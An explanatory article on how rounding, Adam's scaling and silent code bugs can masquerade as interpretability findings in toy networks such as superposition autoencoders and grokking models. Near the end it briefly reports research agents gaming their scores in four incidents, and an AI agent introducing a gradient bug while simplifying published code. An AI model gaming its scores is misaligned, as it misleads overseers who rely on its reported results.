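# Numerical artefacts and optimiser failures that can pass for interpretability findings in small neural networks

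## Toy networks, Adam and floating-point numbers

A toy network is a neural network small enough to inspect weight by weight, trained on an artificial task whose structure the researcher knows in advance. Toy networks are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by studying its weights and activations (the numbers its layers pass on). Because the researcher wrote the task, they can compare a claim about how a toy network works with the truth, whereas nobody has a list of right answers for a large language model.

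Toy experiments often run long after the network has fitted its training data, when the error is close to zero. Rounding errors and quirks of the training procedure can then produce patterns that look like discoveries. An artefact is a misleading pattern that comes from the arithmetic, the training procedure, the code or the measurement rather than from what the network learned about its task. Recognising one takes some knowledge of the tasks, the optimiser and how computers store numbers.

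### The ReLU autoencoder

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Their network compresses a list x of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

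x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is its transpose, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of x stands for one feature. It is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between x and x', weighted by the importance the experimenter assigns to each feature. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i.

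Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features. With the ReLU and sparse inputs, it can keep more by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. The input (0.5, 0) becomes h = 0.5, then (0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. The input (0.5, 0.5) becomes h = 0, and the network loses both features. If the two features rarely occur together, the average error is still lower than if the network kept only one of them.

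Larger cases produce striking shapes. When Elhage and colleagues squeezed five features into two dimensions, dense inputs gave two features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity four features formed two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% all five formed a pentagon. For bigger networks the paper measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

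where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions the scores clustered at a few fractions, among them 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). During training, single features jumped from one score to another, and the loss dropped as they did. Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that the geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

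A variant of the network also has a ReLU on the hidden layer and is trained to output the absolute value of each input. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons on 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons, which is called computation in superposition. On denser inputs, each neuron represented a single feature, so the hidden layer had a privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates behaved differently from random directions.

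### Modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Experimenters usually choose a larger, prime modulus. With 97 there are 97² = 9,409 input pairs and 97 possible answers, so the network chooses among 97 classes. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 follows 4. Experimenters train the network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest to see whether it learned the rule or memorised the examples.

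Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered that a network can learn the rule long after fitting its training data, and named this delayed generalisation grokking. In their best-known run, on division mod 97 with half of the table for training, the network fitted its training pairs in under a thousand steps, but accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to catch up. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, report that the delay disappears unless network size, data size and weight decay (which shrinks every weight a little at each step) are all in the right range. The share of pairs used for training matters too. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20%, on the ground that larger shares remove the delay, while *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces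 it with the original 50%. Two grokking experiments on the same task may therefore differ in settings that determine whether the delay appears.

What the network learns is unusually clear. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the pairs mod 113. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. The weights contained waves. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, with k a whole number, the network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, which places the numbers on a circle. Its middle layers combine these with the identity

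cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b mod 113. At a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. The network Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, and the five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

Together, the two settings produce four kinds of finding: regular geometry, sudden jumps during training, coordinates that line up with features, and networks that seem to compute more functions than they have neurons.

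### Gradient descent and Adam

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error. The gradient g of a weight θ is the rate at which the loss changes with θ. Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, θ ← θ − ηg, where η is a small learning rate, so a tiny gradient gives a tiny step.

Most toy experiments use a different rule, Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For every weight separately, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. At step t it computes

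mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero. The usual settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. AdamW, the version common in grokking experiments, adds weight decay as a separate term.

Take one weight whose gradient is 10⁻⁶ at every step. Gradient descent would move it by 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. Under Adam, m₁ is 10⁻⁷, which the correction turns into 10⁻⁶. Likewise v₁ is 10⁻¹⁵, which becomes 10⁻¹², with square root 10⁻⁶. The step is

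0.001 × 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.00099

or 99% of the step that a gradient of 1 would have produced. The size of the gradient has cancelled out. Kingma and Ba count this among Adam's advantages, because it makes a sensible step size easy to choose. Only epsilon limits the effect. When the gradient shrinks to 10⁻⁸, the same size as epsilon, the step halves, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it falls to about 0.00001.

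The two averages also decay at different rates. Suppose the gradient has stayed at 10⁻¹⁰ for a long time and then jumps to 10⁻³. The first update after the jump adds a tenth of the new gradient to m, but only a thousandth of its square to v. The resulting step is about 0.0032, which is about 300 times the previous step and three times the nominal step size. The next few steps are larger still.

When a network has almost finished learning a toy task, its gradients are very small nearly everywhere. Adam can still move its weights at full speed, in directions set by quantities so small that much of their value may be rounding error.

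### Floating-point numbers and absorption

A computer stores a real number as a sign, an exponent and a significand, which is scientific notation in base 2. For example, 6.25 is +1.5625 × 2², with sign +, significand 1.5625 and exponent 2. The number of exponent bits sets the range of sizes that a format can hold. The number of significand bits sets how finely the format divides the interval between one power of 2 and the next, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows roughly in proportion to their size. In fp32, the usual format in toy experiments, positive numbers can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but the first number above 1 is about 10⁻⁷ away from it.

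| Format | Significant bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest number that vanishes when added to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039 |
| fp32 | 24 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| fp64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

(In PyTorch's *Type Info* (2025), part of the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, the gap goes by the name eps. It has nothing to do with Adam's epsilon.)

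The last column describes absorption, the loss of a small number when a computer adds it to a much larger one. For example, the exact sum of 1 and 3 × 10⁻⁸ lies between 1 and the next number fp32 can store, 1.000000119. It is closer to 1, so the computer returns exactly 1. Subtracting 1 again gives 0, although fp32 can store 3 × 10⁻⁸ by itself. The order of operations therefore matters. Adding 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 a million times, one addition after another, leaves 1, but summing the million small numbers first and then adding the 1 gives about 1.03.

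Published values differ by a factor of two for the smallest number that fp32 can add to 1 without losing it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger fp32 number. The limit is 2⁻²⁴, half that gap, because computers normally round to the nearest available number, so anything above half the gap rounds up.

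Absorption can stop a weight from moving at all. Suppose a weight of 1 is stored in bf16 and Adam takes its full step of 0.001. The step is well under 0.0039, so the sum rounds back to 1, and the same thing happens at the next update. A plot of that weight would show a flat line at 1, which a reader might mistake for convergence.

### Softmax and cross-entropy

In a classification task such as modular addition the network outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

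q_k = e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(z_j)

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log q_t, where q_t is the probability assigned to the correct class t. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0 and the first is correct, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the loss is 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit k is q_k minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the gradients in this example are −0.12 and +0.12. In exact arithmetic, the gradients always sum to zero.

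Computing the softmax formula as written fails for large logits. In fp32, e^z exceeds the largest number the format can hold once z passes about 88 (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*). *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) gives the example of logits 10, 100 and 1000. The second and third exponentials overflow to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number". The standard remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all of them first. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. In the example, the logits become −990, −900 and 0, and the result is 0, 0 and 1.

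The remedy can cause absorption. After the subtraction, the largest logit always contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum, and on a confident prediction the computer adds a very small positive number to it for every other class. Once the prediction is confident enough, the gradient for the correct class rounds to exactly zero, an error that Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

Overflow is easy to notice because "not a number" values spread through the weights and ruin the run. Lost precision is harder to notice and more dangerous for interpretability, since training continues and still produces plots. Kloberdanz and colleagues collected 252 numerical fixes and related changes from the code histories of the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, and found that overflow caused 47% of the errors and loss of precision caused 34%.

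### Absent structure and idle structure

A misleading pattern may exist only because the computer departed from the intended mathematics. One example is the slingshot, a recurring cycle late in training in which weights grow, the loss spikes and training recovers. Researchers had mostly attributed it to the dynamics of optimisation. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that the spikes disappear when training runs in fp64, and that moving only the loss calculation to fp64 is enough to remove them.

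A poorly chosen measurement can mislead in a similar way. Networks that had learned modular multiplication appeared to need every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. The transform suited to multiplication reveals a few clean frequencies in the same kind of network.

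The other possibility is that the pattern is in the weights but has little to do with the task, because the optimiser put it there. Adam, for instance, rescales each coordinate separately, which might make single coordinates stand out even where neither the task nor the architecture distinguishes them. A different optimiser might remove such a pattern, but higher numerical precision would not. Rounding errors during training also alter the weights, and loading those weights in fp64 does not undo this, so the experimenter has to repeat the training at higher precision to find out whether rounding caused a pattern.

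A network can contain structure that resembles the task without using it. Pearce and colleagues show a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then went back to memorising with periodic embeddings. Periodic weights alone are therefore poor evidence that a network adds by going round a circle. Nanda and colleagues had better evidence because they removed parts of the computation and measured the effect. Performance fell to chance when they removed the key frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95%. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that networks whose weights can take only two or three values tend to learn similar Fourier algorithms, so the periodic structure does not depend on high-precision weights. However, that comparison changed the precision of the weights and does not rule out rounding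 errors in the loss.

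## Checking that the code does what the experimenter intended

A bug in the training program can look like rounding error or an optimiser effect, so it makes sense to check for bugs before testing for either. The troublesome bugs are the silent ones, where the program runs, the loss falls and no error message appears. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, which found that 24.3% of the bugs had produced wrong results without a crash.

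### Initial loss, one batch and one step

An untrained classifier should give each of its K classes a probability of about 1/K, so its cross-entropy should start near −log(1/K) = ln K, which is 4.57 for addition mod 97 and 4.73 for addition mod 113. A much higher starting loss means that the network gives high probability to wrong classes, usually because its initial weights are too large. A much lower one points to a mistake in the loss calculation or to weights that have already had some training, since a network with random weights has not learned to use its input. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, a library of 18 automatic checks, found widely used image classifiers that start at two to six times ln K with their default settings.

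A similar baseline for the ReLU autoencoder is the error of a network that always outputs zero. The average of x² for x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so at sparsity S this network has an expected squared error of (1 − S)/3 per feature, before any weighting by importance. At 90% sparsity that is 0.033. If the trained autoencoder's error is above this baseline, the geometry of its weights is not worth interpreting.

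The next check is to train on a handful of examples until the network fits them perfectly. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* is the usual reference for it. It catches faults that the initial loss cannot reveal. Suppose the code applies softmax to the logits and then passes the result to a loss function that applies softmax again. The initial loss is still about ln K. But the second softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1, so even a perfect prediction has a loss of

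log(1 + (K − 1)/e)

which is 3.59 for K = 97. The network can reach 100% accuracy while its loss stays above 3.59. The experimenter therefore has to require a loss near zero, because a falling loss is not enough. When Gwardys reproduced a bug of this kind from the programming forum Stack Overflow, a one-batch test that asked only for a 10% drop in the loss missed it.

An autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer may be unable to fit a large batch even when its code is correct. With m hidden dimensions, it can reproduce any m + 1 inputs exactly if WᵀW projects onto the span of the differences between them and b adds the remaining component, which is the same for every input. A batch size of m + 1 is therefore safe for this test.

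The last quick check is to copy every weight matrix, take one training step and confirm that each matrix has changed. Weight decay should be off, since AdamW shrinks a weight even when its gradient is zero. A matrix can stay unchanged without there being a bug, because some designs start a layer at zero, which blocks the gradient to earlier layers for one step. In one image model that Gwardys tested, the gradients in one branch were so small that Adam's updates left the fp32 weights unchanged.

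Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 working models to measure how many such checks would catch. An alarm counted only if the check did not also raise it on the unmodified model.

| Planted bug | Caught by fitting one batch | Caught by checking that weights change | Caught by all of torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer exists but the network never uses it | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| The gradient stops halfway through the network | 0% | 82% | 96% |
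| The optimiser lacks the last layer's weights | 5% | 82% | 96% |
| The learning rate is zero | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| Half of the input never reaches the network | 8% | 5% | 96% |
| Examples in a batch leak into one another | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| All 17 kinds | 24% | 44% | 78% |

The weight-change column also includes a test for infinite or "not a number" outputs. Fitting one batch is a poor test because most of these bugs leave the network able to learn something; if one layer is stuck, for example, the others compensate.

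But tests with planted bugs overstate how well the tool works. Gwardys classed nine of 28 real PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow as silent bugs, and checks on the model could catch only three of those nine. The other six were in the surrounding code. One program, for example, shuffled the inputs and the labels independently. A network trained on modular addition with that bug would memorise its training pairs and never generalise, which an experimenter could easily report as a failure to grok.

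### Checking gradients by finite differences

PyTorch works out most gradients automatically, but interpretability code often contains hand-written ones, for example to pass a gradient through a step that has none. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare advise comparing any hand-written derivative with an independent calculation, and the simplest is a finite difference: change the input slightly and see how much the output changes. The central difference uses a small step h in both directions:

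f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Two errors compete in this estimate. The first comes from the curvature of f. Expanding both terms as Taylor series gives

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h = f′(x) + (h²/6) f‴(x) + …

so a smaller step reduces it. The second comes from rounding. Let u be machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next number in the format. The computer rounds each value of f by up to about u|f|/2, so the difference can be wrong by u|f|, and dividing by 2h turns this into u|f|/2h. A smaller step makes it worse. The total error is roughly

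E(h) = h²|f‴|/6 + u|f|/2h

Setting the derivative of E to zero gives h|f‴|/3 = u|f|/2h², and therefore

h³ = (3/2) u |f| / |f‴|

When f and its third derivative are of similar size, the best step is close to the cube root of machine epsilon.

| Format | Machine epsilon | Best step | Error at that step, if f and f‴ are about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| fp64 | 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

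A real loss involves many operations, each with its own rounding, so the errors in practice are larger.

PyTorch has a function called gradcheck that makes this comparison. In PyTorch's source code the default step is 10⁻⁶ (confusingly also named eps), and the two gradients may differ by 10⁻⁵ plus a thousandth of their size. That step suits fp64 and is far too small for fp32. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the derivative is exactly 2. In fp32 the two shifted inputs round to 1 + 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 1.013 × 10⁻⁶. Their squares round to 1 + 1.907 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 2.027 × 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is

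3.934 × 10⁻⁶ / (2 × 10⁻⁶) = 1.967

The error is 0.033 and the tolerance is about 0.002, so a correct gradient fails. With a step of 0.005, the error would be below 0.00003. The manual for PyTorch's gradcheck warns that the check will probably fail below double precision. In a forum thread, *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a user had this problem with an ordinary linear layer and was told to convert everything to fp64 or raise the step to between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

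ReLU can cause another false alarm in a gradient check. At exactly zero, its central difference is (h − 0)/2h = 1/2, while PyTorch uses a gradient of 0. If a ReLU autoencoder's offsets start at zero, the ReLU is evaluated at exactly zero whenever the input is all zeros, which happens 59% of the time with five features at 90% sparsity. Starting with small random offsets avoids the problem.

Gradient checking finds faults that the quick checks cannot. Gwardys wrote a small program whose hand-written gradient was missing a factor, and neither fitting one batch nor checking for weight changes caught the error. But passing a gradient check shows only that the gradient matches the function in the code. That function may still be wrong, fp32 training may round where the fp64 check did not, and the optimiser may mishandle a correct gradient.

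### The frozen encoder

In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, Simon (2025) eventually discovered a faulty optimiser step while training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each input as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use such networks to find features. This one had an encoder from 384 inputs to 1,536 hidden units, of which only the most active few stayed on, and a decoder back to 384. It ran on the graphics processor of an Apple laptop. The loss levelled off too early, and changing the learning rate, schedule or network size did not help.

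Simon inspected the weights directly and saw that the decoder was changing, but every encoder weight still had its initial value to the last decimal place. Gradients were reaching the encoder, and the largest was 2.35 million, comparable with the decoder's 6.64 million. The encoder weights moved under plain gradient descent but not under Adam.

Simon then inspected Adam's two running averages. For the encoder, the average gradient (m in Adam's formula) reached 196,000, while the average squared gradient (v) was exactly zero. Gradients that large cannot have squares that average to zero. And if v really had been zero, Adam would have divided by epsilon alone and taken a step of about

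0.001 × 196,000 / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰

The weights should have exploded, and they had not moved at all.

The problem came from running the calculation on Apple's graphics processor. Switching to fp64 had fixed it, which suggested a rounding error, but that processor doesn't support fp64, so Simon had also moved the calculation to the CPU. Running in fp32 on the CPU worked just as well, so the precision wasn't the cause.

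It was still unclear why only the encoder failed. Simon compared the two weight matrices and found that they were stored differently in memory. A computer normally stores a matrix row by row, and PyTorch calls such a matrix contiguous. To transpose a matrix, PyTorch leaves the numbers where they are and changes the rule for reading them, so the result is non-contiguous. Simon's code had initialised the encoder as a copy of the transposed decoder, and the copy kept the non-contiguous layout. Adam's running averages then had the same layout as the encoder. Storing the encoder in the normal layout made it train.

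Testing Adam's operations one at a time narrowed the fault to two of them. PyTorch uses addcmul_ to add the squared gradient to v and addcdiv_ to apply the final step to the weights. On the Apple processor, both received a temporary contiguous copy of a non-contiguous matrix, wrote the correct result into it, then discarded the copy. If only addcmul_ had failed, the weights would have exploded and the bug would have been obvious. Because addcdiv_ failed too, the encoder's weights did not change.

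Simon was using PyTorch 2.2.1, and version 2.4 had already fixed both operations. But the functions that fill a matrix with random numbers had the same fault, and as of PyTorch 2.10 they still had it on versions of macOS before 15. On those systems, using these functions to initialise a transposed matrix leaves its previous values unchanged.

Simon found the bug before interpreting any features, so we can only infer what a less careful researcher would have concluded. Each hidden unit would have responded to a direction chosen at random before training, while the decoder learned to reconstruct the data as well as it could from those responses. The features would probably have looked muddled, and a researcher might have blamed the data or sparse autoencoders in general. Some measurements would have looked impressive, because the encoder's directions would have been perfectly stable throughout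 training and two runs with the same seed on different datasets would have had identical encoders. The identical encoders could have passed for evidence of universal features. The decoder would also have drifted away from the encoder it started out matching, which a researcher could have taken as evidence that networks read a feature along one direction and write it along another.

The case also shows that the order of checks matters. The encoder's failure to update disappeared under a different optimiser and appeared to disappear in higher precision, so a researcher who ran those tests first could have attributed it to Adam or to rounding. Comparing the weights before and after one step would have shown immediately that the encoder was frozen.

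A slightly stronger version of that comparison uses Adam's formula. On the first step, the bias-corrected averages of the gradient g and its square are just g and g², so Adam subtracts ηg/(|g| + ε) from each weight, where η is the learning rate. Without weight decay, every weight whose gradient is much larger than ε in magnitude should move by almost exactly η, in the direction opposite to its gradient. A few lines of code can test this for every weight in a toy network.

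### Property-based testing and a fault in a published fix

An ordinary software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with a known answer. In property-based testing, the programmer instead writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. Maaz (2026) used this method in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* to test the rule that the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, which holds because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

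Maaz tested the rule on softmax itself. For each output probability qᵢ, the derivatives with respect to all the logits should cancel:

qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ qᵢqⱼ = 0

Dividing the derivatives for the correct class by −q_t gives the gradient of the cross-entropy, so if those derivatives don't sum to zero, the error passes into training. Maaz used Hypothesis, a Python testing library, to generate up to 10,000 lists of fp64 numbers, had PyTorch compute the derivatives, and checked that each sum was less than 10⁻¹² of the total size of its terms.

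PyTorch's softmax gave a wrong derivative for the logits 0 and 37. The derivatives of the larger probability with respect to the two logits should be −8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and +8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the second came out as zero. This is softmax collapse, and the check found it without any prior suspicion of rounding. The tolerance had to be relative to the size of the terms, because an error of 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ would pass any ordinary absolute threshold.

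A second rule concerned distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The student's gradient should be zero when both networks have the same logits. PyTorch broke this rule even with logits of 0 and 1, giving a gradient of about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, because it computed the two sets of probabilities by different sequences of operations.

Barron and colleagues had already described both errors in October 2026 and published replacement functions. When Maaz ran the same tests on the replacements, the distillation rule passed, but the softmax produced "not a number" gradients for some very large inputs, which PyTorch's original function did not.

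The cause was the way the code computed a logarithm. Let s be the sum of the exponentials of all logits except the largest, after subtracting the largest. Softmax needs log(1 + s). The published code computed log s and then applied the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which gives the same value. If every other logit is effectively minus infinity, s is zero. The output is still correct, but to get the gradient the computer multiplies the slope of softplus at minus infinity, which is 0, by the slope of log s at zero, which is infinite, and the result is "not a number". Maaz fixed this by applying log1p, a standard function for log(1 + s), directly to s, because its slope at zero is 1.

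Causal attention in a transformer routinely produces extreme logits, which are otherwise rare in practice. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the program sets the logits for later positions to minus infinity. For the first position, every logit except its own is minus infinity.

Barron and colleagues corrected the code and added an erratum thanking Maaz. Their internal code, which produced all the results in the paper, had never contained the fault. The fault appeared to have come from "an over-eager agent", an AI system that simplified the code for publication, probably to make it resemble the paper's equations. The training results therefore stand, but anyone who copied the first published version ran a different program from the one that produced them. Comparing outputs would not have revealed the difference, because only the gradients were wrong. According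 to Maaz, Barron and colleagues said that they had also used AI in the original work, finding and fixing the two rounding errors with Google's Gemini Flash 3.7.

Experimenters can check the code for toy experiments against many other rules. In modular addition, the label for (a, b) must equal the label for (b, a). In almost any network, the output for one example must not depend on which other examples share its batch. Gwardys tested this second rule on GCViT, an image model in a popular library, and found that the code was combining information from different images, which the loss and accuracy curves did not show.

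### Silent errors in libraries and agent-written code

Large training systems have the same problem. Wen and colleagues, at Amazon, checked three training frameworks on five recent language models in September and October 2026 and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Such faults are hard to detect from the loss curve. *TTrace* (2025) reports that runs with silent bugs can have loss and gradient curves similar to those of a correct run.

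Wen and colleagues compare each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, they recompute the optimiser's update separately in fp64, and they fill the network with NaNs before loading saved weights so that any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. Both methods work just as well on a toy network.

Repeating a few steps on another device also helps catch silent library bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) lists disagreement between CPU and GPU among the most common types. Compilers, which rewrite a model's code to make it faster, can also introduce silent bugs, which *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) calls understudied. An experimenter can rule out both sources for a toy network by running it uncompiled on a CPU. Small numerical differences are normal, however. Gwardys's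 batch test once raised a false alarm because a GPU's reduced-precision mode rounded an example differently depending on the other examples in the batch, by about 0.02% of the output's size.

AI agents now write much of the code that researchers run. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that bugs are widespread in such code, most often in what it computes and in its stability. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents foresee defects that nobody has mentioned. They collected 212 human-written changes to open-source software that had each introduced a defect, later repaired, and gave the original tasks to eleven models. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the defect. When the instructions described the defect, the success rate rose to 91.2%.

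The tasks came from general software, so the percentages may not carry over to research code. Still, an agent that misses an unstated requirement can usually meet it once it is stated, so a researcher who delegates an experiment should include the expected initial loss, the first-step rule and the zero-sum rule in the request as tests. Asking for more care is less reliable. Patel and colleagues found that prompting agents to anticipate problems raised the score of one model, Claude Opus 5, by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often reduced success on the task itself. Popular code-review instructions didn't help.

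Agents can also find the researcher's mistakes. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, one agent found that a function supplied by the human operator gave NaN ("not a number") gradients at a point the experiment needed, and documented a fix. Other agents reported a checking program that crashed because someone had left its placeholders unfilled. Agents also gamed their scores in four incidents, and in two of these they described the exploit in their notes before the operator noticed it in the results.

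## Checking the training task for unintended terms

A program can pass all of these checks and still train the network on a different task from the one its author describes. The gradients are correct and the weights change, but the loss contains an unintended term. If the network can use that term to lower its loss, a researcher who doesn't know about it will credit the network with an ability it lacks. This happened with a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

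### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wanted to test a new method for splitting a network's weights into mechanisms on a network whose internal mechanisms were already known. Their network receives 100 numbers, each zero 99% of the time and otherwise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, it should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

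The input reaches the output by two routes. A fixed random matrix W_E, whose 100 rows are unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, first maps the inputs to a list of 1,000 numbers. A residual connection carries this list unchanged to the output, where W_E converts it back to 100 numbers. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons also takes the list as input and adds its own contribution. Training changes only the weights into and out of those neurons.

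On paper the residual connection supplies xᵢ and the neurons supply ReLU(xᵢ). One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the obvious solution computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the other 50. Ignoring a feature costs nothing when x is negative and x² when it is positive. Averaged over a uniform x between −1 and 1, that is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

The half of the features that are ignored have a loss of 1/6 each and the rest have none, so the naive loss is 1/12, or 0.0833, per feature. This figure counts only the times when a feature is active, which makes networks trained at different sparsities comparable. Outputting a small constant for each ignored feature barely helps when inputs are this sparse. The best constant, 0.0025, lowers an ignored feature's loss by about 0.4%.

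The trained network reached about 0.06. It treated all 100 features alike, computing each with several shared neurons and undershooting the target, so an input of 1 gave about 1.6 instead of 2. This is roughly how computation in superposition should look. Braun and colleagues called it "compressed computation" instead, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should and could not settle the matter.

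### The mixing matrix

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found the source of the low loss in the residual connection. Sending x through the embedding and back gives W_E W_Eᵀx. This equals x only if the rows of W_E are exactly at right angles, and random rows in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly so. Subtracting this fixed contribution from the target leaves what the 50 neurons really have to produce:

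x + ReLU(x) − W_E W_Eᵀx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. The diagonal of M is zero because the rows of W_E have length one. Each other entry is minus the dot product of two random unit vectors, with a typical size of 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032. M therefore adds a faint random mixture of the other 99 inputs to every label, and Bhagat and colleagues call it the mixing matrix.

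The entries of M are small, but an active input x disturbs 99 other labels. The squared disturbances add up to 99 × 0.001 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033 on average, which is 40% of the naive loss. A network that used the naive solution and ignored M would have a loss of about 0.116. The trained network's loss was about half that. Either it was computing ReLUs in superposition despite the noise, or the noise was making the task easier.

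A rough argument shows how noise could help. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the labels equal

(½I + M)x + ½|x|

M makes the linear part matter more in some directions than in others. Without it, every direction matters equally, and 50 neurons can capture only half of the linear part. Along an eigenvector of M (a direction that M only scales, by a factor λ), the linear part has coefficient ½ + λ, and for this embedding λ runs from about −0.7 to 0.5. Where λ is close to −½, the two terms nearly cancel, so the network loses little by ignoring those directions and can use its neurons for the rest. This argument leaves out the |x| term, so it can't predict the loss exactly, but it suggests what to look for in the weights.

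### Retraining without the term

To test whether the Mx term or something else about the 1,000-dimensional embedding explained the earlier results, Bhagat and colleagues removed the embedding and trained a plain layer of 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, with an M they chose. With the original M, this simpler network reproduced the results, so nothing else about the embedding was responsible for them.

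With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network that computed 100 ReLUs in superposition should have fit clean labels at least as well as noisy ones, so this result is strong evidence against that explanation.

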